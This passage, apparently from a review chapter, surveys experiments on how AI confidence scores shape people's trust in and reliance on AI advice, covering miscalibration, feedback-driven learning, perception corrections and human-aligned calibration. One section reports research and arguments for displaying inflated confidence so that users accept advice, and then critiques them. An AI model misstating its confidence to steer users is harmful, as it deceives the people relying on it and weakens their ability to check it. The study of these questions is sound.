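| 70% | yes | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | yes | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

Without the statement, overconfident scores raised misuse from 28% to 41%, and underconfident scores raised disuse from 73% to 83%. Li and colleagues define misuse as the percentage of tasks on which a participant switched to a wrong answer from the AI, and disuse as the percentage on which a participant did not switch to a correct one. The misuse percentage must be based on some or all of the nine photographs the AI got wrong, because misuse could not exceed 30% if it were measured over all 30 photographs.

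The disuse rates apparently cover all 21 photographs that the AI got right, including those where the participant had already picked the right city and had no reason to switch. The 73% figure therefore greatly overstates how much good advice people rejected. The differences between groups are easier to interpret. Participants who saw calibrated scores switched to a correct answer on an average of 5.7 of the 21 photographs, compared with 3.5 for those who saw underconfident scores.

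The figure was 5.6 with overconfident scores, so the extra ten points of confidence led people to adopt more wrong answers but no more right ones. One likely reason is that few right ones were left to adopt. Someone who gets 65% of the photographs right when working alone would miss about seven of the 21 correct answers, and participants with calibrated scores were already accepting most of those.

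People without help were right on about 65% of these photographs. If all three groups started at that level, participants reached about 77% with calibrated scores, well above the AI's own 70%, and about 72% with biased scores. A ten-point bias therefore lowered their accuracy by around five points, but they still did better than they would have alone.

The trust ratings alone would not have shown that the bias had any effect. Trust in the AI's predictions averaged between 5.0 and 5.2 on a seven-point scale in all three groups, although adoption ranged from 40% to 70%.

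"Well calibrated" here also means only that the group's average score matched the AI's accuracy. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around that average, and Li and colleagues do not report whether answers with higher scores were right more often. The experiment therefore shows the effect of moving the whole scale up or down, but gives little evidence about scores that are wrong in more complicated ways.

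### Telling users about the bias

The second experiment involved another 126 people. Before the practice round, they read that the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. After each practice photograph, they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end of the round they learned how accurate they and the AI had been. Again, they received no feedback on the 30 main photographs.

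About three quarters of the participants with biased scores now identified the bias correctly (76% for underconfidence and 74% for overconfidence). This was mostly a test of memory, since they had read the answer on the screen ten photographs earlier.

Knowing about the bias did not improve users' results. With overconfident scores, misuse fell from 41% to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed. With underconfident scores, the statement should have encouraged people to accept more answers, but none of the rates changed significantly.

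Trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 with overconfident scores and from 5.0 to 4.4 with underconfident ones, although the AI was as accurate as before. Participants with calibrated scores got the same kind of feedback and saw the AI make as many mistakes, but their trust did not fall significantly, so the drop seems to come from learning that the scores were biased. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, and take overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill or motivation.

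The wording of the statement may also have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap. A participant who subtracted 20 points would read an average score of 80% as 60%, the average that the underconfident AI displayed. Participants who read this statement behaved much like those with underconfident scores, with adoption of 46% and disuse of 80%. The wording can't explain why the statement about underconfidence had so little effect, since its example exaggerated the gap in the same way and should have led people to accept more.

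Anyone who knows enough about a system to write such a warning can usually correct the scores instead. In this task, calibrated scores raised accuracy by about 12 points, compared with 7 or 8 for biased scores with a warning.

### Learning from feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, made the bias much easier to learn. (The two Lis are different people.) Each of their 200 participants did 50 trials. In each trial, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was correct, found out immediately whether it was, and earned a cent for each correct judgment. Watching the dots didn't help, because there were equally many of each colour. The AI counted as correct half the time, and only the score helped participants predict when.

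Participants saw one of four kinds of score. The typical scores in this table are medians.

| Scores | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

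With overconfident scores, the best strategy was to believe the AI only when its score was above about 75%. Participants at first believed it too often, judging 62% of its wrong answers correct in the first ten trials. In the last ten trials, they judged 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right answers correct. By then they did as well as the people with standard scores.

### A model of the mental correction

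To describe what participants had learned, Li and Steyvers assumed that a person turns the stated confidence $c$ into a perceived accuracy $v$ by a straight line on the log-odds scale:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The intercept $b$ is the person's baseline trust, which shifts their reading of every score up or down. The slope $w$ is how sensitive they are to differences between scores.

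Someone with an intercept of −1 and a slope of 1 reads a stated 90% as about 77%. A 90% score means odds of 9 to 1, which have a logarithm of about 2.2. Subtracting 1 leaves 1.2, which corresponds to odds of 3.3 to 1, or about 77%. The same person reads 50% as 27%. Someone with an intercept and slope of zero reads every score as 50%, and someone with an intercept of zero and a slope of −1 reads 90% as 10%.

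Engineers use the same formula to recalibrate systems, as in the correction that turned system C into system B in the earlier example. An engineer fits the slope and intercept to a record of marked answers, while the participants had to work theirs out mentally, one answer at a time.

The learning rule describes how they might do so. After each trial, let $g$ be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is $\delta = g - v$, and the person adjusts both numbers in proportion to it:

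$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,\delta, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,\delta\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ determine the size of the adjustments. Suppose the person who reads 90% as 77% gets an answer scored 90% that turns out to be wrong, so $\delta$ is −0.77. With learning rates of 0.3 for the intercept and 0.1 for the slope, the intercept falls from −1 to −1.23 and the slope from 1 to 0.83. The person will read the next score of 90% as about 64%. An answer scored 50% can't change the slope, because its log-odds are zero.

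Li and Steyvers fitted the model to each participant's judgments. At the start, the average intercept was 0.60 and the average slope 0.69, so a typical participant read a score of 90% as 89%, 50% as 65%, and 10% as 29%. With overconfident scores, the average intercept then fell to −1.9, so participants read 50% as 13%. With underconfident scores, it rose to 2.5.

Participants learned most from the outcomes that revealed the bias in the AI's confidence scores. With overconfident scores, participants adjusted their baseline trust more after the AI's errors (a learning rate of 0.46) than after its correct answers (0.29). With underconfident scores, they adjusted it more after correct answers (0.51) than after errors (0.14).

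The slopes, which rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in the three groups without reversed scores, are harder to interpret. Participants may have come to see larger differences between high and low scores, or they may have switched to always giving the likelier answer without changing their beliefs. Switching would also make the estimated slope steeper, because the model assumes that a person who thinks the AI is 70% likely to be right will answer "correct" 70% of the time, the probability matching that Spain and Bliss saw in their radar task.

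### When high scores mean low accuracy

With reversed scores, participants were right only 42% of the time at first, because they assumed that high confidence was a good sign. They improved to 69%, but this average combines two very different groups. Li and Steyvers called participants non-learners if they were right on 60% or less of the last 20 trials. With reversed scores, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. (The split is rough, since someone who guessed on every trial would have about a 13% chance of counting as a learner.)

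By the end, the learners had an average slope of −2.15, so they took a high score as a sign of error. The non-learners had a slope of 0.01. They had stopped believing the scores but had not discovered that they could read them in reverse, so they ignored an almost perfect clue. After the AI's errors, the learners adjusted their slope about 30 times as fast as the non-learners.

Users are unlikely to meet a system whose scores are completely reversed. But scores can be reversed on one kind of question, for example if a system is most confident when it repeats a popular misconception. These results suggest that many users would not work out that the scores were reversed, even if they learned the right answer every time.

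### Why people learned the bias in one study and missed it in the other

The most obvious difference is feedback, which Li and Steyvers gave on all 50 trials. Li and colleagues gave none in their first experiment and stopped after ten photographs in their second. In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted to the quality of an AI adviser only when they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had always been right persuaded them no more often than one that had always been wrong. Something similar seems to hold for human advisers. According to *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (2022), when people have information about accuracy, they penalise advisers for being confident and wrong.

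Participants in the dots experiment also had no competing judgment, since they could not count the dots and their only task was to judge the AI. People looking at a photograph of a city have their own opinion about it, and they have to weigh that opinion against the AI's answer while working out how far to trust its scores.

The scores for the dots were also far more informative than real ones. Someone who knew the pattern could have correctly judged whether the AI was right 97% of the time. The distributions Li and Steyvers used imply an AUROC above 0.99, whereas the stated confidence of the language models Hayes and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.61. Even the standard scores were not calibrated, since answers scored 60% were right about 96% of the time. Nearly every answer above a certain score was right and nearly every answer below it was wrong, which is much easier to learn than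 a gradual change from 60% to 70%.

The bias was also larger for the dots, where the overconfident scores were almost 20 points too high on average, twice as much as for the cities. Ten photographs are too few to reveal a bias of ten points, even with perfect feedback, because a perfectly calibrated AI whose scores average 80% will still get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

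People can learn to correct for a large, constant bias in confidence scores if they find out whether each answer was right. Weather forecasters work under roughly those conditions, but they don't apply to someone who asks a language model a few questions a day and rarely learns whether the answers were right.

### After a run of confident errors

A bias can also appear suddenly, for example when a user moves to a subject the system knows less well. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence score. The questions were about made-up facts, so nobody could know or look up the answers. For each question, participants used the score to judge whether the AI was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgment, and then found out.

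One group saw only scores that the researchers considered calibrated. Another saw ten questions with such scores, then five that the AI got wrong with scores between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more with calibrated scores. After the five confident errors, this group bet an average of about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and correctly judged whether the AI was right 78% of the time, compared with 89%. A third group saw five correct answers with scores between 10% and 40%. These lowered bets less than the confident errors did, but lowered winnings almost as much. From then on, participants gained 5.2 cents per question if they had seen no misleading scores, 4.2 after the underconfident ones and 4.0 after the overconfident ones.

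Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

One error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five errors, participants eventually relearned how to read the scores, and their judgments became almost as good as those of people who had seen no errors. But they were still reluctant to rely on their reading of the scores, and their bets stayed lower.

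Some caution made sense at first, because the five errors scored above 55% and wrong answers outside that run never did. But in the 45 questions that followed, participants would have seen about 24 answers with scores above 55%, all of them right. Someone who updated steadily on this evidence should have recovered most of their trust by the end.

The bets measure trust in the AI's answers only indirectly. Participants could also bet that the AI was wrong, so a large bet shows that they were sure what the score meant. The size of a bet also depends on the participant's attitude to risk. Someone who wanted only to maximise expected winnings would bet the full ten cents whenever they thought their judgment was more likely right than wrong, but even participants who had seen no errors bet less than that.

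Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.9 cents on that kind of question and by 0.5 cents on the other. Betting less on both is reasonable if the same fault affects both, but users cannot easily tell whether it does. They may therefore trust a system's scores too little on one subject because it was overconfident about another.

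The dots experiment seems more encouraging because its bias never changed, so a participant could find the right correction and keep using it. In the betting game, the right correction changed twice, and participants who had adapted to the errors then had to undo what they had learned. The game's 60 questions also came in one short session. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that people often use real systems in bursts, and that longer gaps might weaken the effect.

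### High, medium and low confidence

When a system describes its confidence in words, users have no number to correct. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 184 adults from the general public, who worked on 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study had been right on about a quarter.

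The researchers classified each piece of advice separately. They called it calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Eight puzzles had calibrated advice, seven had miscalibrated advice, and the other five had advice with medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated advice but by only 2 points with miscalibrated advice.

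This use of "calibrated" differs from the usual one, in which even a well-calibrated system must get some of its confident answers wrong. The difference in accuracy mainly shows that people followed the labels, which helped when the label matched whether the advice was correct and hurt when it didn't. When the advice was correct, the miscalibrated cases were the same as the low-confidence cases, so the experiment can't separate the effect of calibration from the effect of confidence level. The puzzles also differed between the categories and came in a fixed order, so their difficulty may explain part of the gap.

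In the study by Fregosi and colleagues, participants who started with a wrong answer usually rejected correct advice when the AI was only slightly confident in it. The study uses an index that is above 1 when these participants reject correct advice more often than they accept it. The index was about 6 when the AI was slightly confident and about 0.5 when it was highly confident. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while participants were right on a quarter. Because the labels hardly separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, participants would have done better to ignore the labels and accept all its advice.

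Participants also rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues think people may have sensed the mismatch between confidence and correctness in the other cases. But the difference is small, and a somewhat larger share of high-confidence labels among the calibrated cases could explain it more simply, because ratings depended much more on the label (2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low) than on calibration.

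### Misreading calibrated scores

Even a calibrated score may have the wrong effect if people misread it. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, took this idea from prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for the perceived probability is

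$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

Here $w$ is a function of the probability, not a slope. With $\gamma = 0.71$, which earlier research estimated for Americans, people treat 90% as about 79% and 10% as about 17%. Nizri and colleagues therefore reversed the formula, so their display shows about 90% when they want people to act as if the chance were 80%.

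They tested this on forecasts of rain and of whether borrowers would repay loans. For rain, ordinary recalibration cut the network's ECE from 0.089 to 0.008. Participants saw a rain forecast and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, they rated how likely they were to approve the loan, and could revise the rating after seeing the forecast. In both tasks, calibration alone did not make decisions follow the forecasts more closely. Adding the correction for perception to the calibrated scores raised the correlation between decisions and forecasts significantly above that of every other version. Trust ratings again did not clearly differ.

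A higher correlation means that people followed the scores more closely, but not necessarily that they made better decisions. One curve also may not fit every task. Li and Steyvers estimate that participants in the dots experiment read 90% as about 89% before they had any feedback, so a display that exaggerated high scores would have misled them. The two studies' results are more similar for low scores, which people in both seem to have read as higher than they were.

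## Showing more confidence than the system has

Nizri and colleagues altered calibrated scores so that people would act on the true probability. A designer could also show whatever number leads users to the most correct answers, even if they don't end up believing the true probability. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* with roughly calibrated advice (ECE 0.074). People gave better final answers when the display exaggerated the advice's confidence.

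### Whether people move, and how far

Participants answered questions with two options by placing a marker on a scale that ran from certainty in one answer, through "unsure" in the middle, to certainty in the other. They then saw the AI's advice on the same scale and could move their marker. They earned more for confidence in a correct answer and less for confidence in a wrong one.

About half the time, people left the marker where it was. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* describes similar behaviour in earlier research, where people often ignored advice completely, occasionally moved part of the way towards it, and sometimes adopted it in full. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore modelled behaviour in two stages. One small neural network estimates the probability that a person will move the marker by more than 3.5%, which they counted as moving at all. Another estimates how far the person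 will then move it. Both networks use the person's first answer, the advice, and details such as age, education and opinion of AI. The model predicted that people would be most likely to move the marker when confident advice contradicted them.

The researchers used this model to find a better display. If $c$ is the AI's confidence in the answer it recommends, which is at least 50%, the display shows $s$, where

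$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = \alpha\,\log\frac{c}{1-c} + \beta.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the score stays the same. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the recommended answer stays the same but the displayed score is higher. A score of 60% appears as 80%, because its log-odds rise from about 0.41 to 1.41. A score of 90% appears as 96%, and one barely above 50% appears as 73%.

To choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, Vodrahalli and colleagues minimised the expected penalty on people's final answers. If a person moves with probability $m$, this is

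$$(1-m)\,L(\text{first answer}) + m\,L(\text{revised answer}),$$

where $L$ is the negative log likelihood used to train classifiers. Both $m$ and the revised answer depend on the displayed score. The best curve jumped sharply just above 50%, so that even very unsure advice looked fairly confident. The researchers took this as a sign that advice is of little use to people until it reaches a certain level of confidence.

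### Four tasks

The tasks were to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in Reddit comments, and a person's income level from census data. Each task had 32 questions. This table shows how people did in the data used to build the model, when the advice was not exaggerated.

| Task | People alone | People after advice | Advice itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
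| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Census | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited 50 new Americans for each task and randomly gave them either ordinary or exaggerated advice. Stanford HAI's article *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) reports that exaggerating the advice increased accuracy by 2% to 6%, depending on the task. Accuracy rose more on the art and cities tasks than on the sarcasm and census tasks. For these participants, the researchers report a statistically significant effect on confidence in the correct answer, but not on accuracy.

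They repeated two of the tasks with British participants, using the curve fitted to Americans. Exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on art and by 1.7 on cities. With only about 25 people in each group, the result for cities could easily be due to chance. Across both countries, the improvement in accuracy was significant (p = 0.009).

### Why exaggeration helped

In every task, people would have been more accurate if they had accepted all the advice. After receiving advice with unexaggerated confidence, they were less accurate than the advice itself by 15 points on art, 10 on cities, 4.5 on census and 2 on sarcasm. Exaggerating the AI's confidence helped more in tasks where people had been rejecting more good advice. Almost anything that pushed them towards the AI's answers would have made them more accurate.

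Another test on the art task supports this explanation. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave some participants advice that always showed the same confidence, either almost certain or halfway between "unsure" and certain, so the confidence level didn't indicate which answers were more likely to be right.

| Advice shown | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scores | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% | 19.0 points |
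| Exaggerated scores | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% | 28.5 points |
| Always halfway | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% | 26.5 points |
| Always almost certain | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 29.1 points |

The adjusted gain accounts for differences in people's first answers. It gives every starting position equal weight, including rare ones such as being sure of the wrong answer, so it is much larger than the plain gain. On this measure, advice that was always given with near-certainty helped as much as the fitted curve. The groups are too small to show that the information in the scores was worthless, but persuasion alone could explain the improvement.

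Exaggeration should help less when the AI has less of an advantage over people. In the researchers' simulations, it added 3.1 points to final accuracy when the advice was right 85% of the time, 1.9 at 79%, and 0.7 at 75%. If that trend continued, the benefit would disappear at about 73%, close to the accuracy of people working alone. This may explain why Li and colleagues found that overconfidence hurt people identifying cities, a task where the AI was right 70% of the time and people alone about 65%. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their advice was always more accurate than people on average, and that calibrated advice may be better in other conditions.

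The source of the advice also made exaggeration safer than it would be with many real systems. The "AI" advice was the average of an earlier group's first answers. When that average was wrong, most people had probably leaned towards the wrong answer too, so following it would rarely turn a new participant's correct answer into a wrong one. Exaggerating a neural network's confidence could do much more damage if the network made mistakes that people rarely make.

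This could happen with a simplified user described in the paper's appendix, who follows contrary advice only if its score is more than ten points above their own confidence. Suppose this user is 70% sure of one answer and the AI recommends the other. Assume that the user and the AI are both calibrated and rely on independent evidence, and that the two answers were equally likely at the start.

| AI's true score | Chance that the AI is right, given the disagreement | Score shown with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ | What the user does |
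|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 56% | 89% | switches, and should |
| 60% | 39% | 80.3% | switches, and should not |

With honest scores, the user would keep their own answer in both cases. Exaggerated scores raise their chance of being right from 44% to 56% in the first row and lower it from 61% to 39% in the second. Vodrahalli and colleagues calculated the ideal display for such a user, which raises a score only when switching helps, and only enough to make the user switch. But this display depends on the user's first answer, so two people could see different scores for the same advice.

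Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback on individual questions, so their experiment could not show what happens when people discover the exaggeration. In a study by Dhuliawala and colleagues, participants bet less after the system made a run of confident errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between the two results, because Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study how the effects of miscalibration develop over time.

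### Adjusting scores for how people perceive probability

Nizri and colleagues took their correction from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed. The correction raises large probabilities and lowers small ones, so a 20% chance of rain appears as about 13%.

The exact correction has no simple formula, so Nizri and colleagues used an approximation. They report that its average error is under one percentage point, but it overshoots for high scores:

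| True probability | Exact correction | Approximation | Vodrahalli's formula with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| 80% | 91% | 94% | 92% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.8% | 96% |

An event that fails to happen one time in ten would appear almost certain. The approximation even gives slightly more than 100% when the true probability is 95%.

The experiments compared five versions of the forecasts: uncorrected, calibrated, calibrated and then adjusted for perception, adjusted without calibration, and paired with random outcomes. Each version had 30 participants in the rain task and 35 in the loan task, and each participant saw 20 cases. After each case, participants learned the outcome, had to recall both it and the forecast, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

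Only the random version clearly lowered trust, and trust did not change significantly between the first case and the last. But 20 cases are too few to reliably tell an 80% chance from a 94% one, so this does not show that people would accept the altered numbers in the long run.

Decisions most closely followed scores that were both calibrated and adjusted, although in the loan task the difference from scores that were only adjusted was not significant.

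Nizri and colleagues take this as evidence that the adjustment fits people's perception. But the adjustment moves scores towards 0% and 100%, so a simpler explanation may be that people find it easier to respond consistently to extreme forecasts. The random version used similar numbers, but it can't rule this out because its participants also saw that the forecasts had nothing to do with the outcomes, and so had good reason to ignore them.

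The strength of the adjustment also came from a general international survey, not from people reading forecasts of rain or loan repayment. Participants in the loan task earned up to ten cents for each good decision and lost up to ten cents for each bad one, so their bonuses could have shown whether the adjustment improved decisions. The average bonus was 31 cents out of a possible two dollars, but Nizri and colleagues do not compare bonuses between versions.

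### Why people follow confident advisers

Research on human advisers had already shown that confidence can persuade. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes two competing accounts of how people respond to it. In the first, people assume, as a shortcut, that a confident adviser is a good one. In the second, they consider whether the adviser's confidence is justified, so unjustified confidence backfires.

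To find out when each account holds, they asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. For each of five photographs, a fictional adviser suggested a ten-pound range, with an average confidence of either 95% or 30%. Some advisers were right every time and others wrong every time. Some participants learned for free how accurate the advice was, some could learn this only by giving up one of the lottery tickets they could earn for good estimates, and the rest never learned it. The researchers measured persuasion by weight of advice.

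| Feedback on accuracy | Weight given to confident advisers | Weight given to unconfident advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available at a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When feedback was free, confidence had no significant effect, and people gave much more weight to accurate advisers than to inaccurate ones (0.82 against 0.53). Confident advisers who kept being wrong also got the lowest credibility ratings. Without feedback, confident advisers were more persuasive whether they were right or wrong.

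Confidence also discouraged people from checking when they had to pay for feedback. They bought feedback on an average of 0.6 out of five photographs when the adviser was confident and 1.6 when the adviser was not. Exaggerated scores might therefore lead users to check an AI's answers less often, which would make the exaggeration harder to discover. Vodrahalli's participants could not check the advice, so their experiment could not measure this effect.

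Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, found that people benefited from advice but gave it too little weight. Their 89 participants judged the direction of moving dots with the help of seven artificial advisers. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants on average, so the best weight to give their answers was about 0.5, but participants gave them 0.36. With an adviser 20 points more accurate than themselves, participants gained 16 points in accuracy, but a statistical model that made the best use of the same information was 12 points more accurate than they were.

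Participants also gave too much weight to an adviser's average confidence. A rise in average confidence increased the adviser's influence about as much as an equal rise in accuracy, even though average confidence did not indicate which adviser was better and participants learned the right answer every time. Exaggerating confidence can therefore make people less likely to ignore good advice, but it works equally well for an adviser that doesn't deserve more attention.

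Honestly telling users how good the AI is did not solve the problem in a second experiment by Zonca and colleagues. Before participants started, they were told their own accuracy and average confidence, those of each adviser, and how well each one's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants used this information only slightly, and overall their use of advice was no closer to the best possible than in the first experiment.

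### The case for altered scores and the case for honest ones

In the Stanford HAI article, James Zou, one of Vodrahalli's co-authors, defends exaggerating an AI's confidence because people also make errors when they ignore honest advice. Someone who keeps a wrong answer because 70% confidence seemed too low gains nothing from that figure being accurate. Zou argues that the AI with the best scores on standard measures is not necessarily the one that helps people most.

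This argument is strongest when people misread the number. Li and Steyvers used a straight line to describe how people read scores, and the formula for exaggeration has the same form. Someone with an intercept of −1 and a slope of 1 reads a displayed 80% as 60%. Showing this person 80% when the true score is 60% corrects for the misreading and leaves them with the right belief.

But people differ in how they misread confidence scores, and their misreading can change. In the dots experiment, Li and Steyvers estimated that participants at first read 80% as about 83%, so a similar user would take an exaggerated score almost at face value. Participants who got feedback learned to correct for overconfident scores. If users learned to correct for exaggerated scores too, the benefit would disappear unless the designer exaggerated more.

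People may also reject advice for reasons unrelated to the number, such as a preference for their own answer. Exaggeration then offsets that preference with a false belief instead of correcting a misunderstanding, and the false belief can affect other decisions. Suppose a doctor should operate only if the chance of disease is above 75%. If the system showed its actual score of 60%, the doctor would order another test, but if it showed 80%, the doctor would operate. The curve that produced the most correct yes-or-no answers doesn't factor in the consequences of a wrong decision.

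Altered scores are also harder to check. A hospital can test an unaltered score of 80% by counting how often answers with that score are right, but it can't test an exaggerated 80% this way unless the designer reveals the formula. A company could use the same method to make customers buy more by replacing the penalty for wrong answers with one for lost sales. Sah and colleagues note that many professional advisers earn money when people follow their advice, whether or not it is good.

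Vodrahalli and colleagues say their method needs testing in new settings, and Zou accepts that an overconfident AI could talk people out of correct answers. For now, the evidence supports exaggeration only as a way to get people to accept advice that is clearly better than their own judgment. A designer who knows the advice is that good could instead show the honest score and recommend accepting the advice. Zonca's second experiment suggests that facts about accuracy may not be enough to change people's behaviour, but its participants got no instructions on how to use those facts. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not compare exaggeration with an honest score plus a recommendation, so it is unclear whether users need to be misled.

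## When calibrated scores conflict with the user's own confidence

A score can be perfectly calibrated over all cases and still mislead in the cases where the user already leans one way. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) identified this problem in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, and it remains even if the user reads every score correctly. A separate problem is that people may misread calibrated scores or prefer their own answers, and one response to that is to exaggerate the scores.

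Their model covers decisions with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wrist is fractured. The user first forms one of a few levels of confidence, such as "low" or "high", that the answer is yes. The user then sees the AI's score, which also expresses the chance of a yes, so a score of 40% means that the AI's answer is "no" with 60% confidence. The user may know things the AI doesn't. For example, a doctor can feel the wrist, but the AI has only the X-ray.

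A policy is a rule for turning the system's confidence and the user's own confidence into a decision. It is monotone if raising either confidence, with everything else the same, never changes the decision from yes to no. A doctor with a monotone policy who treats a patient when both confidences are 70% would also treat that patient if both were 80%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call users with monotone policies rational.

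### Four groups of patients

Suppose a doctor's patients fall into four equally large groups.

| Doctor's confidence | Network's score | Chance of a fracture | Best answer | Best monotone answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 60% | fracture | no fracture |
| Low | 60% | 30% | no fracture | no fracture |
| High | 40% | 20% | no fracture | no fracture |
| High | 60% | 90% | fracture | fracture |

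The network's scores are perfectly calibrated. Of the patients scored 40%, half have a 60% chance of a fracture and half have a 20% chance, which averages 40%. Of those scored 60%, half have a 30% chance and half have a 90% chance, which averages 60%. The doctor's confidence is also slightly informative, because 45% of the low-confidence patients have a fracture, compared with 55% of the high-confidence ones.

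The best policy gives the more likely answer in each group. It is right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, or 75% on average. But it isn't monotone, because it answers "fracture" when doctor and network both lean against one, and switches to "no fracture" when either becomes more confident that there is one. The best monotone policy answers "fracture" only when both lean towards it. In the first group, where both lean against a fracture, it is right 40% of the time instead of 60%, so its average falls to 70%. That is still better than following the network alone (60%) or the doctor alone (55%), so the score helps this doctor, but less than it could.

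Such a reversal can arise when the doctor knows something the network doesn't. Perhaps the doctor has low confidence when the wrist isn't swollen, and in those patients the network's higher scores come mostly from old, healed fractures. A higher score then means the network is less likely to be right about an unswollen wrist but more likely to be right about a swollen one. Calibration averages over both groups, so checking the network's scores would not reveal the problem.

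Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that there are infinitely many situations with calibrated scores and an informative user in which no monotone policy matches the best possible one. Improving the AI doesn't necessarily help. In some cases they constructed, the score is the exact chance of a yes given everything the AI can observe, but monotone policies still fall short because of what only the user can observe. The proof doesn't show how common such situations are.

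Not every reversal does harm, either. As with the icing alarm, how bad each kind of error is determines the probability above which it is worth acting, and a reversal matters only if it crosses that threshold. The example assumes that both errors are equally bad, so the threshold is 50%. If treatment were so risky that it was worthwhile only above 65%, the best policy would be to treat only the last group. That policy is monotone, so the doctor would lose nothing from the reversal.

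The word "rational" is also debatable, because a doctor who had seen the table would be foolish to stick to a monotone policy. The assumption is more convincing as a description of people who don't know the table, and some evidence supports it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed data that Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected on four tasks, and found that a higher score moved people further towards "yes" whatever they had first thought. Many participants in the dots experiment never learned to use reversed scores. The doctor's problem is harder, because the scores are reversed for only half the patients, and which half depends on the doctor's own confidence.

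### Alignment and multicalibration

The remedy is to rule out the reversals. Let $h$ be the user's confidence, $b$ the AI's score, and $Y = 1$ a yes. The AI's scores are perfectly aligned with the user's confidence if

$$P(Y=1 \mid h, b) \le P(Y=1 \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'.$$

If the system's score and the user's own confidence are both at least as high in one case as in another, the first case must be at least as likely to be a yes. The example breaks this rule twice. The first group has a 60% chance of a fracture, but the chance is only 30% in the group with a higher score and 20% in the group with a more confident doctor.

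With perfect alignment, some monotone policy is always optimal. The best policy answers yes wherever the chance of a yes is above the threshold. If that chance is above the threshold for one combination of confidences, perfect alignment guarantees that it is also above the threshold for every higher combination, so raising a confidence never turns a yes into a no.

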